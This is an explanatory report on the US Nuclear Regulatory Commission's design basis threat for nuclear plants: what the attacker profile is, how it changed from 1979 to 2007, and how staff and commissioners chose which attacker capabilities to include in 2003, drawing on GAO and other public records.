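# The design basis threat in nuclear security and adversaries beyond it

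## What a design basis threat is and what it is for

A design basis threat (DBT) is a written description of the attackers that a nuclear facility must be able to defeat. It covers their numbers, skills, equipment and tactics, and the company running the facility must plan its barriers, alarms and guards around it. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the DBT for the commercial reactors it licenses and oversees. The NRC has had design basis threats in its regulations since 1979 and has revised them several times, most prominently after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The company that holds the NRC licence, called the licensee, and its private guards are responsible for defeating the described attackers.

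### What an attacker could do at a nuclear site

A reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown because the fission products in its fuel continue to decay. In the first seconds they give off some six or seven per cent of the reactor's full power, and equipment has to keep removing heat long afterwards. Used fuel, which operators keep in pools of water at the site, needs cooling too. In *Options and Recommendation for Physical Security for Advanced Reactors*, a paper from the NRC's chief staff official to its commissioners, Doane (2018) wrote that losing this cooling at a large plant can damage the core or the used fuel and then release radioactive material. She expected newer designs to release less, and more slowly.

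The NRC calls an attempt to bring this about radiological sabotage. Its glossary entry *Radiological sabotage* defines the term as any deliberate act against a licensed plant or transport, or a component of one, that could "directly or indirectly" endanger the public through exposure to radiation. Because of the word "could", an act may count even if no radiation escapes.

Estimating how likely anyone is to try is much harder. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, addressed the subject. NRC officials told GAO that there was a general credible threat to the country's plants, but that they knew of no current intelligence pointing to a specific plan. The report also cited the 9/11 Commission's finding that the original plan for the September 2001 attacks had nuclear plants among its possible targets.

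A plant has more than one way of keeping its fuel cool, so the loss of a single pump usually requires only a repair. Security planners therefore think in terms of target sets. A target set is the smallest group of equipment whose loss could lead to a radioactive release (planners also include actions that operators must take). If either of two cooling systems is enough by itself, the two together form a target set, but neither does alone. Attackers must disable every item in a set, so guards can prevent a release by protecting one item in each set.

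Which target sets matter depends on who is attacking. The NRC's proposed rule *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would let licensees base their protection on "achievable" target sets. A set is achievable if the attackers in the design basis threat could disable it, nobody could compensate for its loss in time, and the loss would irreversibly push the radiation dose past a reference value. The analysis would leave out any set those attackers could not disable.

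Some fuel plants raise another worry, because they hold plutonium or highly enriched uranium that someone might want for a weapon. Here the crime is theft, or diversion, where a person with lawful access to the material sends it somewhere it should not go. The NRC concerns itself most with what it calls formula quantities of strategic special nuclear material. "Strategic" covers plutonium, uranium-233, and the uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more, and the formula that gives the category its name is

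grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium) ≥ 5,000.

Plants licensed to hold that much are Category I fuel cycle facilities. Ordinary power reactors burn low-enriched fuel, so, as Doane explained, they must protect against the sabotage threat but face no extra requirements aimed at theft. That division may become less clear, because many of the small experimental reactors now seeking licences need fuel of an intermediate grade, enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* mostly criticises the 2026 proposal but praises it for tightening protection of that fuel against theft.

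### The two threats in the regulations

The legal definition stands in section 73.1 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the government keeps up to date online as the eCFR. In the version of 16 July 2026, the eCFR's *Purpose and scope* contains two design basis threats, one for radiological sabotage and one for theft or diversion, and licensees must use them to design their protection. For sabotage the attacker has these features:

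- an outside force that may attack violently, by stealth or by deception, as one group, as several groups or as separate individuals, at one entry point or many;
- people with good training, including military skills, who are willing to kill or be killed and know enough to find the equipment that matters;
- help from someone inside, who may take part or may only pass on information;
- automatic weapons, hand-carried equipment including explosives, and vehicles for land or water;
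- an internal threat, listed separately from the outside force;
- a vehicle bomb, by land or by water, possibly timed to go with an assault;
- a cyberattack.

The list for theft or diversion is almost word for word the same. Almost the only difference is that vehicles in the sabotage text bring attackers close to the plant's vital areas, while those in the theft text simply carry people and equipment. The two threats differ in the attackers' aim, which changes the defence a good deal. Guards get a second chance to stop thieves, who must get out with the material, but saboteurs have no need to leave.

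Some licensees have to defend against fewer threats. For instance, companies that store used fuel under the general licence that comes with a reactor licence need not defend that storage against a waterborne bomb.

None of this gives the number of attackers or the size of a bomb. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the final rule behind most of the current wording, attributes the omission to operational security. The agency wanted the public to know what kinds of attack a plant must withstand, without helping anyone plan one. It put the specifics in separate adversary characteristics documents (an adversary characteristic is one item of the profile, such as the number of attackers). These documents contain classified material or Safeguards Information, which is unclassified security detail that US law keeps from the public. Only people with both clearance and a need to know may read them.

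This arrangement lets the NRC move quickly. It reviews the threat periodically with the intelligence and law enforcement agencies, and can then change the detailed documents without a new rulemaking, provided the changes stay within the general wording of section 73.1. But outsiders can't check the part that matters most. They can confirm that the profile includes a vehicle bomb, but hardly any of them can find out whether the assumed bomb is large enough. GAO remarked that the secrecy had made it difficult for the NRC to ease public concern about security at the plants.

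The regulations require a licensee to have "high assurance" of success. The phrase appears elsewhere in part 73, in the sections on physical protection. According to an NRC draft guide, the section for power reactors requires the licensee's programme to provide high assurance that work with nuclear material does not harm the common defence and security and poses no unreasonable risk to the public. The NRC attaches no probability to "high assurance".

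The Commission treats "high assurance" in security as equivalent to "reasonable assurance", the usual standard in reactor safety. Doane quotes its memorandum of October 2016, which called the two equivalent "when it comes to determining what level of regulation is appropriate". That statement concerns how much the NRC should demand of licensees, and is slightly narrower than saying that the two phrases mean the same thing. By June 2026 the NRC had dropped the qualification. In its proposed rule, it describes the 2016 decision as a finding that the concepts are "functionally equivalent" and that nobody should apply security rules with a "zero risk" mentality. The rule would replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" in six sections of part 73. Unless the NRC adopts that change, "high assurance" remains the legal text, but for a decade it has not meant a stricter standard than the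 one used in safety.

### Why fix an attacker at all

A design basis threat specifies the attacker a plant's defenses are judged against. Any guard force can lose to a larger or better-equipped one, so without a specified attacker no one can say whether a plant is secure, and no amount of spending is clearly enough. Once the attacker is specified, engineers can assess whether the plant could stop that attacker.

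With a defined profile of the attacker, a licensee can work out how long its barriers have to hold, how many guards it needs on a shift, and what this will cost. The NRC can approve or reject the licensee's plan against the profile, and inspectors can stage a mock attack to see whether the defense holds. All of this happened after the 2003 revision. The NRC required licensees to write new security plans and make the improvements in them by 29 October 2004. GAO cites the industry's trade association as saying that security improvements since September 2001 had cost more than $1.2 billion across all 65 sites, or roughly $18 million a site. The profile also gave GAO a standard for judging the result. By November 2005 the NRC had held mock attacks at 20 of the 65 sites, so GAO found it was too early to conclude that every site could defend against the profile.

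The profile also divides up responsibility. In its 2007 rule the NRC described the DBT as the set of attacker features "against which private security forces should reasonably have to defend". That phrase involves a judgement about what attackers are like and another about how much of the fighting a power company should have to do, which intelligence about terrorists could not settle.

### What it is easily confused with

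A threat assessment analyzes what real attackers have done and can do. NRC staff prepare it from other agencies' intelligence, since the NRC gathers none itself. The commissioners then select the design basis threat, an attacker profile that is a requirement rather than a factual finding. They may leave out a capability that their staff found plausible, and GAO found that they did this with two weapons in 2003.

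According to GAO, the design basis threat is the threat that plants must be prepared to meet so that the public has adequate protection, not the largest and most capable terrorist attack possible. So knowing that a plant can defeat this threat does not directly tell us whether it could defeat a larger force.

The name comes from reactor safety, where a design basis accident is a fault, such as the break of a large coolant pipe, that designers must show the plant can survive. For a design basis threat, too, the authorities choose a demanding case and make it the specification. Engineers can estimate from operating records and physics how often pipes break, and installing better valves elsewhere in the plant does not change that estimate. An attacker, however, can study the defences, choose a moment when the backup pump is under repair, and go somewhere easier if the plant looks too hard.

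If two independent backup systems each fail on one demand in a thousand, both will fail by chance on one demand in a million. That calculation does not apply when an attacker sets out to disable both. The sabotage profile therefore describes what attackers can do, not how often they will attack, and planners look for groups of equipment that one force could reach in one attack, however unlikely the whole group is to fail by accident.

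### The international version

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for the peaceful use of nuclear energy, recommends a similar procedure to its member states. Under its current guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021), the state's intelligence services, police, regulator and other agencies first assess together who might steal nuclear material or sabotage a facility, looking at both intentions and capabilities. The responsible authority then uses that assessment to draw up either a design basis threat or a representative threat statement.

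The IAEA's recommendations on physical protection, last revised in 2011, call for a design basis threat where thieves could take Category I material or where sabotage could have high radiological consequences. The operator receives this profile of the attackers, or the relevant part of it, and has to show that its protection works against them. For less dangerous material, the authority can write a representative threat statement, which describes the attackers in less detail. The regulator typically uses that statement itself to decide which measures to require, and the operator complies without having to show that the measures would work against those attackers.

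The guide is not binding, but the amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, in force since 2016, binds its parties to the underlying idea. One of its principles is that a state should base physical protection on its current evaluation of the threat. Under the convention, each state decides whether to turn that evaluation into a fixed profile.

### From a sentence to a guard roster: an invented example

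The following case is invented, figures included, and describes no real site or country.

The threat assessment of an imaginary country lists eleven armed raids on guarded sites in fifteen years. Nine involved four people or fewer, one involved six, and one involved about thirty people backed by a neighbouring country's army. In three of the raids, an employee had supplied information.

A profile of four attackers would cover nine of the eleven raids, and a profile of six would cover ten. The regulator chooses six attackers with hand-carried tools and an insider who passes on information, and it leaves an attack like the raid by thirty to the armed forces. A more cautious regulator could have chosen eight, on the grounds that armed groups learn from one another, because the data don't determine a single correct number.

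The operator of a fuel store can use the profile to calculate how long its barriers must last. The alarms go off when someone breaks through the outer fence. Staff need one minute to confirm the alarm on camera, and the guards need another four to get into position, so the barriers beyond the fence must hold up six people with those tools for more than five minutes. In trials the barriers last eight minutes, which leaves three to spare. If the regulator later adds better tools to the profile and the barriers last only four minutes against them, the store will no longer meet the requirement, even though nothing at the site has changed.

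The guards must arrive in time and also defeat the attackers. If simulations and exercises show that eight armed responders stop the six attackers reliably enough for the regulator, the security plan requires eight on site at all hours, and an inspector can visit at any time to count them. Eight posts take 8 × 168 = 1,344 hours of duty a week. At 36 hours each, the operator needs 38 guards, plus more to cover holidays, illness and training.

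If next year's assessment leads the regulator to raise the profile to eight attackers, and exercises show that stopping them takes ten responders, the roster goes from 38 to 47. American power reactors must already have at least ten responders by law, whatever a site's own analysis shows. In June 2026 the NRC proposed removing that minimum and letting each licensee work out its own number from the design basis threat.

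## How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised its attacker profile, 1979 to 2007

The NRC wrote its first design basis threats into section 73.1 in 1979, apparently not in response to any particular attack. In the 1970s the agency was still working out what security a reactor needed, and it had begun to study how vulnerable some operating plants were. In a 1976 report to Congress, it concluded that properly trained private guards would protect the plants just as effectively as federal guards. The NRC has assumed a private guard force in every version of the profile since then.

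In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, adopted a rule that plants need not defend against an enemy of the United States. The NRC meant its first attacker profile to be consistent with that rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*.

Before September 2001, the design basis threat described different attackers for sabotage and theft. Saboteurs were "several persons", well trained and dedicated, with automatic weapons, explosives and possibly help from a knowledgeable insider. Thieves were "a small group" that could split into two or more teams, and plants holding weapons material also had to guard against a conspiracy among insiders. The sabotage text did not require plants to defend against more than one team. Neither "several persons" nor "a small group" specified a number, and the NRC later called both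 phrases "highly subjective".

### The vehicle rule of 1994

On 7 February 1993 an intruder forced a vehicle into the protected area, the fenced inner zone, of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Three Mile Island Intruder*, it took more than four hours to find the intruder in the turbine building. The NRC was still studying the break-in later that month when a truck bomb exploded in the garage under the World Trade Center in New York.

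The sabotage profile at that time assumed that attackers had no vehicle. According to the staff paper *Amendments to 10 CFR Part 73 to Protect Against Malevolent Use* (Taylor, 1994), the commissioners ordered a change on 29 June 1993. Of the several options before them, they chose one that aimed first at keeping vehicles out and treated bombs as a secondary concern. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expected barriers built to stop vehicles to give some protection against a bomb as well, and it outlined how each plant could work out how much.

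The final rule added to the profile a land vehicle used to carry attackers and their equipment close to vital areas, and a land vehicle bomb. It also required reactor licensees to install vehicle barriers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1994) called the step "prudent" in light of the two events and said the rule would protect vital equipment if a large charge exploded where the barrier stopped the vehicle. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issue 177 Vehicle Intrusion at TMI*, the commission added the bomb in response to the World Trade Center attack. The rule took effect on 31 August 1994, eighteen months after that attack.

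The NRC's list of documents from the vehicle rulemaking includes one from January 1991 that discusses possible weaknesses against attackers using watercraft and refers to a petition for a rule change. The rulemaking left boats out of the attacker profile, and the NRC did not add them to the profile's public text until 2007.

### Orders after September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC turned to orders, which are faster than new regulations. An order binds the licensees it names without the public comment that a new regulation normally requires.

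The order of 25 February 2002, which the NRC called interim compensatory measures, dealt mainly with what plants should do. Licensees had to prepare for a wide range of threats, including the impact of an aircraft, and to consider how they would keep the fuel cool after losing large areas of the plant to fire or explosion. They also had to look for weaknesses in their computer systems. A separate order of 16 October 2002 required facilities that store used fuel in dry casks to protect against attackers' vehicles and vehicle bombs. The regulation had previously exempted them from defending against either.

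The commissioners enlarged the profile for power reactors and Category I fuel plants on 29 April 2003, also by order. They had first collected comments from federal, state and local agencies and from the industry, and had reviewed an analysis of intelligence about attackers' capabilities. The agency's announcement, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, described the new profile as the "largest reasonable threat" that a regulated private guard force should have to defend against under existing law. In testimony to Congress, GAO (2006) judged the process "generally logical and well-defined". Trained staff had based their recommendations on what terrorists had shown they could do, although the commissioners altered some before approving them.

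Licensees had to rewrite their physical security plans, guard training and qualification plans, and contingency plans. The orders brought more guards, patrols and barriers, vehicle checks farther from the buildings, closer coordination with the police and the military, and stricter screening of everyone with access. Plants had eighteen months, until the end of October 2004, to put the plans into effect. The $1.2 billion that GAO cited covers everything the industry had spent on security since September 2001, so the new profile alone must have cost less.

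None of this changed the regulation itself. Until April 2007, section 73.1 still described the attackers as several persons with a four-wheel-drive vehicle, although the NRC had told the plants in 2003 to prepare for a larger threat.

### From orders to a rule

The 2003 orders applied only to existing licensees. The NRC had to amend the regulation to cover future ones, and was already planning to do so before Congress became involved. In August 2004 the commissioners told their staff to skip the usual rulemaking plan and produce a schedule.

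A month earlier, the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group, had petitioned the NRC to raise the profile to cover the capabilities shown on 11 September 2001 "with a sufficient margin of safety". The group also asked for "beamhenges", shields of steel beams and cables standing far enough from the buildings to stop a jumbo jet. The petition drew 845 comments, of which 528 were form letters.

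On 8 August 2005, section 651(a) of the Energy Policy Act added a section to the Atomic Energy Act that required the NRC to start a rulemaking on the profile and consider twelve listed factors. The Act allowed eighteen months to finish the rulemaking, which put the deadline in May 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006).

The NRC published its proposal on 7 November 2005, mainly to make the 2003 orders generally applicable. The draft text already included several of the twelve factors but not others, such as attack from the air, and the agency invited comments on "whether or how" it should address them. Some commenters took this as an admission that the NRC had not yet considered the factors as the Act required, and wanted it to withdraw the proposal and start again. The NRC replied that it had proposed what it thought appropriate at the time and had stayed open to changing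 its mind.

The NRC received 919 comments on the proposed rule, about 820 of them in favour of beamhenges or something like them. A smaller group objected to the procedure, arguing that the real requirements were in the secret adversary characteristics documents, which the agency could change whenever it liked. The industry also objected, and wanted the documents made part of the rule so that nobody could alter them without consulting the plants. The NRC answered both groups that the documents were guidance without legal force, and that the published text contained everything a licensee must obey. But it conceded that future changes to the documents could force plants to change their security plans and add to their burden.

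The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shared the draft documents with the industry's trade association and the states of New Jersey and Illinois while the public was still commenting. In a late draft of its reply to the comments, the agency admitted that its timing had "caused some confusion". That draft is preserved in the record of the commissioners' vote, *Final Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements* (2007). In the published version, the agency omitted the admission and explained that the association had clearance and needed the documents to help plants plan their defences.

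### What the 2007 text changed

The NRC published the final rule on 19 March 2007, and it took effect on 18 April, a few weeks ahead of the deadline. The table compares it with the earlier wording. The middle column is partly inferred because the details of the 2003 orders are secret. The agency said in 2005 that its proposed text reflected requirements already in force under its regulations and orders, so any item in that text that was missing from the old regulation must have come from the orders.

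| Attribute | Regulation before September 2001 | Orders of April 2003 | Rule of March 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams and entry points | Sabotage: "several persons", with no mention of teams. Theft: "a small group" able to form two or more teams | One or more teams, one or more entry points | A single group, several groups, groups plus lone attackers, or lone attackers only; a plant must be able to withstand each |
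| Willingness to die | "Dedicated" attackers | Willing to kill or be killed | Willing to kill or be killed |
| Insider | An individual; for theft, also a conspiracy | No longer limited to an individual | "Inside assistance" and "an internal threat", number open |
| Vehicles carrying attackers | Sabotage: four-wheel-drive land vehicle. Theft: land vehicles | Land and water | Land and water |
| Vehicle bomb | Sabotage only: four-wheel-drive land vehicle, with no mention of a coordinated assault | Land or water, possibly together with an assault | Land or water, possibly together with an assault, for both threats |
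| Cyberattack | Not mentioned | Some language on it | Listed for both threats |

Most of the edits removed a limit. The old text covered weapons "up to and including" hand-held automatic ones, which set an upper limit. The new text uses only "including", which makes those weapons an example. The NRC also deleted "individual" from the passages on insiders, "four-wheel drive" from the description of vehicles, and "several persons" from the description of the attacking force. It explained nearly all of these changes as giving it flexibility. The NRC can now raise the secret figures much further before it has to amend the regulation, but the public text reveals less about how large a threat the plants face.

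The NRC removed conspiracy among insiders from the theft profile without explanation. It replaced the paragraph on conspiracy with one on the vehicle bomb, and mentioned only the bomb in its line-by-line comparison of the two texts. The agency presumably thought that "an internal threat" covered conspiracies.

The final rule made two changes to the proposal, the first to its wording about teams. The proposal had the attackers "operating as one or more teams", and commenters pointed out that a plant could read the "or" as a choice and prepare for one team but not for three. A licensing board had noted the ambiguity in 2005, in a case about the Catawba plant. The staff denied that the phrase was ambiguous and kept it in the draft that went to the commissioners. The published rule replaced it with the four modes of attack in the table, and the NRC added that a defence that works only against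 a single group, or only against several smaller ones, does not comply.

The other change was that the NRC explicitly included cyberattacks, which it had considered implied in its proposal. It defined a cyberattack as the ability to exploit weaknesses in a site's computers and communications to alter or destroy data and programs, lock people out, or stop a system and the equipment it controls. The NRC maintained that this placed no new burden on existing plants because the orders of 2002 and 2003 already covered cyberattacks.

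Some commenters suspected that the NRC had limited the profile because of cost. That would have been unlawful, because a federal appeals court had ruled in 1987 that the NRC may not weigh economic factors in deciding what level of protection is adequate. The agency denied it and attributed the limits to threat assessments, its own experience, and the restrictions on what private guards may legally carry. It acknowledged, however, that costs might play a part when it decides how plants should implement particular requirements described in the secret documents.

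### The twelve factors

Congress had told the NRC to consider the factors, but the agency insisted that this did not require it to include them. Even so, most of them influenced the text in some way.

The first factor was the attacks of 11 September 2001, from which the NRC drew two features of its attacker profile, the willingness to kill or be killed and the use of several modes of attack. Commenters also wanted the profile to include a force comparable to the nineteen hijackers. The agency replied that government reports disagreed about how to count them. The official terrorism report for 2001 described four separate but coordinated hijackings, which implies groups of four or five, while the FBI treated the day as a single act by four teams, which implies one group of nineteen. The NRC said that it had included both views in a statistical analysis of group sizes, but it did not say which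 carried more weight.

Another factor was an attack by several coordinated teams of "a large number of individuals". The rule included the teams but did not specify the number of attackers. Commenters asked for protection against groups of up to two dozen. Instead of giving a number, the agency described its method. Staff had looked at hundreds of terrorist attacks over several years, including the few very large ones, and compared the results with a study of attacks on guarded facilities and of terrorists' training manuals. Since the NRC will not discuss the size of the force, any figure in the press or in a watchdog's report is unconfirmed.

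Congress had also listed attackers with sophisticated knowledge of the plant and help from several employees. The new wording no longer limits the threat to one insider, and it describes attackers who know enough to identify the equipment they need to reach. One commenter asked the NRC to count police officers and National Guard soldiers posted at a plant as possible insiders. The NRC refused because they do not work for the licensee, the agency has no authority over them, and they cannot enter the protected area unescorted. If an attacker had infiltrated a force that came to help, the plant should treat that person as an outsider using deception.

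The NRC explicitly added suicide attacks to the profile, though it said it had assumed such attackers since its first version. In response to the factor on large explosives and modern weapons, it added a waterborne bomb and removed the limit on weapons. In response to a broad factor on physical, cyber, biochemical and other threats, it added cyberattacks but nothing new on biochemical attacks. For the latter, it kept the "incapacitating agents" of the old text and noted that armed responders must have gas masks.

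Congress had put water-based and air-based threats together in one factor, but the NRC included only the water-based threats in its design basis threat, reasoning that active defence against aircraft needs military weapons.

Three factors added nothing to the profile. The NRC reasoned that fires, including long ones, result from an attack and so cannot be characteristics of an attacker, and it pointed to the 2002 order on fires and explosions. It had dealt with attacks on shipments of used fuel in another order and planned a separate rule on them. It also reasoned that emergency planning around the plants did not belong in a description of attackers, and said it had reviewed that planning after 2001 and improved it by other means. For instance, plants were to notify the agency within fifteen minutes of a security event.

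The last factor, theft or diversion of nuclear material, already had its own profile, so the dispute was over which facilities had to defend against it. Two commenters objected that research reactors holding Category I amounts of highly enriched uranium did not have to defend against either profile. The NRC kept the exemption, arguing that most such reactors hold small amounts of material, in a form that is hard to disperse or handle. It also defended its decision to waive several anti-theft requirements at Catawba, a power plant that it had allowed to test four fuel assemblies containing plutonium. The theft profile technically applied to these assemblies. But each was over twelve feet long and weighed about 1,500 pounds, less than six per cent of the fuel was plutonium, and a thief would have needed an elaborate process to extract it.

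### The vote

The five commissioners sent in their written votes in November and December 2006 and affirmed the rule on 29 January 2007. Chairman Klein and Commissioners McGaffigan, Merrifield and Lyons approved it. Commissioner Gregory Jaczko approved it in part and disapproved it in part.

Jaczko supported the profile as a broad framework and thought the secret documents should include any capability within it that intelligence showed to be appropriate. But he considered the framework too narrow in two places. The text required defence against "a" vehicle bomb, and he wanted it to say clearly that there might be several, because the press had reported attacks overseas with more than one. He also wanted it to cover attackers arriving by air, as it already covered those arriving by land or water. He did accept the exclusion of deliberate airliner crashes for existing reactors, since they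 had measures to limit the damage, but said new plants should be designed to survive such a crash.

He was careful not to accuse his colleagues of failing to consider intelligence, and suggested "only that the process to do so should be improved". He wanted the regulation to be able to cover several bombs or an airborne force if intelligence ever pointed to them. The majority left both passages as they were.

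Jaczko agreed that there was a limit to what the NRC could ask of private guards, but he set it at capabilities that belong exclusively to the military and said that it had nothing to do with money. He also complained that the Commission had no public criteria for deciding what goes into the profile. GAO had asked for explicit criteria the previous March, but in the final rule the NRC rejected "detailed, prescriptive criteria" as unduly restrictive. Surprisingly, GAO later marked its recommendation as implemented, citing the attributes that the same rule had added.

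In December, four groups, including the petitioner and the Union of Concerned Scientists, had written to the commissioners that the rule gave too little protection against ground and air attacks. McGaffigan replied in his vote that "we cannot base the DBT on worst-case speculation about potential threats." He described the September 11 attackers as pilots and thugs with box cutters who had no known paramilitary training. He argued that a competent force of that size would have to train together, so the police, with help from an alert public, would be much more likely to detect it. He thought beamhenges would add almost no protection at exorbitant cost.

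### Profiles that follow attacks

The NRC made two large additions to the public attacker profile between 1979 and 2007, each after an attack. It added the vehicle bomb in a rule that took effect eighteen months after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. It added a larger attacking force in 2003, more than nineteen months after the September 11 attacks, and gave plants another eighteen months to prepare. The 2007 rule mostly put existing orders into regulation.

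The NRC maintains that it does not wait for attacks. It has reviewed the threat periodically since 1979, and its staff consider tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for. Considering the last two categories allows the agency to anticipate attacks. It may have done so with cyberattack, which it made an explicit part of the threat after a national strategy of February 2003 forecast that such attacks would become more frequent and more capable. The NRC cited that strategy in making the change. The 1991 watercraft paper is evidence against the agency's position, since the NRC knew of the subject a decade before it acted.

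In his vote, Lyons argued against adding the air threat. He warned that rules focused on one specific threat, especially one that the rest of the government was already addressing, could waste resources and draw attention away from new ones. This is a reason not to fit the rules too closely to the last attack, and it also supports Jaczko's request for wording broad enough to cover attacks that nobody has yet tried.

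The dates of the public revisions also do not show how alert the agency was between them, because it may have changed the secret documents without changing section 73.1.

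## How an attacker's capability is admitted to the profile or left out

The public text of section 73.1 shows when the NRC changed its attacker profile, but not how its staff decided which weapons to include. The April 2003 revision is unusually well documented because GAO auditors read the staff's threat papers, the draft profile, the industry's written objections and the commissioners' votes, and interviewed three of the four commissioners who had taken part. They published their account in March 2006 and kept the secret details for a classified version.

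### The screen

In 1999 the NRC's threat assessment staff began developing the adversary characteristics screening process, a set of criteria meant to make their recommendations more predictable and consistent. They used it for the 2003 revision and afterwards, for instance to assess new intelligence about weapons that the revised profile had left out.

The staff first search intelligence reports for capabilities that attackers have shown. They then apply an initial screen, which GAO says removes, for example, capabilities already in the profile and those that a foreign military would be more likely to use than a terrorist group would.

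The staff judge whatever remains on further factors:

- Who has shown the capability: a group that operates across borders or inside the United States, or one that operates only in a foreign country.
- Where it happened: in North America or another stable society, or in a country with an insurgency or civil war. The NRC reasons that attackers in the United States would find it harder to keep a plot secret and to move people and equipment.
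- How often attackers have used it, and how easily they could get it on the open or the black market.
- What they used it against, how, and why. A target guarded about as well as a nuclear plant is better evidence than a lightly guarded one, such as the Moscow theatre that Chechen rebels attacked in October 2002.

If the answers leave doubt, the staff can ask the intelligence agencies for more information. They then decide whether to recommend including the item in the profile, and their office reviews and endorses the decision before the commissioners see it. Until September 2001 the staff reported to the commissioners twice a year. They suspended those reports while they worked on the new profile and resumed them in October 2003. The NRC's *Threat Assessment*, a web page last updated in March 2020, describes a yearly review and says the staff notify the commissioners immediately if something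 calls the profile into question.

All of these factors except availability concern things attackers have already done. None of the factors GAO lists concerns how much harm the capability could do at a reactor, although these are examples and the list may be incomplete. The public account also gives no weights for the factors, which can easily conflict. For example, a weapon that terrorists have used abroad for decades but never in the United States scores high on frequency and low on location, and the analyst has to decide which matters more.

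### What the staff recommended

The staff had little evidence to work with, because most terrorist attacks had happened outside the United States and hardly any intelligence concerned nuclear plants specifically. To set the number of attackers, they therefore looked at the size of terrorist cells worldwide, counting the people who took part in an attack but not those who supported it. They chose a number within the range of most known cells and rejected a larger one because a bigger group would run a greater risk of detection before it could strike. They also concluded that several cells like those of September 2001 would not necessarily all attack the same plant.

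Intelligence and law enforcement officials told GAO that they had no information that contradicted this reading, but they stressed how uncertain the size of an attack was. Their answer is weak support for the reading, because there was so little intelligence about attacks on nuclear plants that they probably could not have contradicted a somewhat larger number either.

The staff based some items more on professional judgement than on intelligence. They limited the weight that each attacker could carry, relying on the experience of colleagues and contractors with security backgrounds, who had to balance equipment against speed. For the waterborne bomb, they considered intelligence on earlier attacks, the payload of the boats usually found near plants, and the point beyond which a bigger charge would add little damage. The staff therefore considered consequences at least when sizing an item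 they had already admitted to the profile.

They recommended against including attackers who enter a plant by air. Their review of past attacks had not shown significant use of that tactic against fixed sites.

### What changed after the industry commented

In January 2003 the staff sent a draft to the nuclear industry, other federal agencies and the authorities of affected states. They asked the industry what a private guard force could reasonably defend against, what each item would cost and how long the work would take. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, objected to three items.

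The first was the vehicle bomb. NEI argued that a bomb of the proposed size was improbable, that the authorities would probably detect it, and that some sites did not have enough land to put barriers far enough away. It was willing to accept a smaller bomb, and the staff then cut the size to the one NEI had proposed. They said that attackers had rarely used bombs as large as the one in the draft, and that including one would not be reasonable or practical.

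NEI also objected to a number of weapons. It estimated that defending against one of them would cost each of 65 sites between $1 million and $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year after that. It added that these weapons, like the larger bomb, were typical of an enemy of the United States, against whom plants need not defend. The staff removed several of them, on the grounds that attackers had rarely used them in armed assaults, or that terrorists had seldom used them even though they were widely available and used by violent criminals in the United States. The staff kept one weapon despite NEI's objection because, by their analysis, it had been a staple of terrorist arsenals since the 1970s.

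The third objection was to including an insider who joins the attack violently. NEI estimated that defending against such an insider would cost each site $2 million to $8 million for equipment, plus $5 million a year for extra personnel, or $325 million a year across the industry. The staff kept the item, although by NEI's figures it was the most expensive of those for which GAO reports a cost.

The staff overruled NEI on the most expensive item and on the weapon with the longest history of use, so the industry does not appear to have simply dictated the profile. Officials at both the NRC and the Department of Energy also gave independent support for a smaller bomb, telling GAO that most vehicle bombs in terrorist attacks had been smaller than the one the NRC finally chose.

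But the staff's explanation for dropping the other weapons is incomplete, because they recommended some of those same weapons for the profile used at plants that hold material usable in a nuclear bomb. They had left the weapons out of the reactor profile for being too rare in armed assaults, and that rarity applies equally to fuel plants, so something else must have made the difference. The NRC suggests that stealing bomb material could have much worse consequences than sabotage, and that thieves would need greater capabilities because they also have to get out.

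### What the commissioners changed

The final staff paper reached the commissioners in April 2003, with a summary of the comments, NEI's estimates of cost and time, and an updated threat assessment. One of the five seats was vacant, and any change needed three votes. The commissioners accepted most of the staff's proposal but removed two more weapons, lowered the weight each attacker could carry and softened the provision on insiders.

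| Item | Staff's analysis | After comments | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Raised to within the range of most known cells | No change reported | Accepted |
| Vehicle bomb | Larger than before | Cut to the size NEI proposed, still larger than before | Accepted |
| Weapons | Longer list | Several removed, one kept despite NEI's objection | Two more removed, including the one the staff had kept |
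| Insider | May take an active part | Kept despite NEI's objection | Kept, but a programme for checking employees' reliability can reduce the likelihood |
| Weight carried | Limit set by judgement of speed against load | No change reported | Lowered |
| Entry by air | Left out | Left out | Left out |

The staff's evidence for including the two weapons was strong by the standards of this process. One had not been used in the United States, but authorities had found it in weapons caches there. The other was readily available and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The staff had concluded that attackers could plausibly use either against an American plant. The Commission left both out and gave no reason in the memorandum recording its decision.

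Individual commissioners gave different reasons in their votes. One regarded the weapons as typical of an enemy of the United States. Another agreed that the threat data showed an increased possibility of their use, but wanted the staff to assess whether a private force could reasonably defend against them. A third wanted to include both weapons, along with others the staff had not recommended, and told GAO that he supported one of them partly because he thought the defence was affordable.

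One commissioner favoured the larger vehicle bomb from the earlier draft. He recognised that some sites lacked the land to defend against it and suggested exempting them, so that they would prepare for a smaller bomb. The majority preferred the staff's reduced figure for every site. NEI's point about land applied only to some sites, and his proposal would have addressed it without lowering the standard for the rest.

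Three commissioners thought the weight the staff assumed attackers would carry needed further study, since a heavier load might slow the attackers and weaken their force. The commissioners also relied on a long-standing NRC assumption that background checks, substance abuse testing, psychological evaluation and yearly review by supervisors make an active insider less likely.

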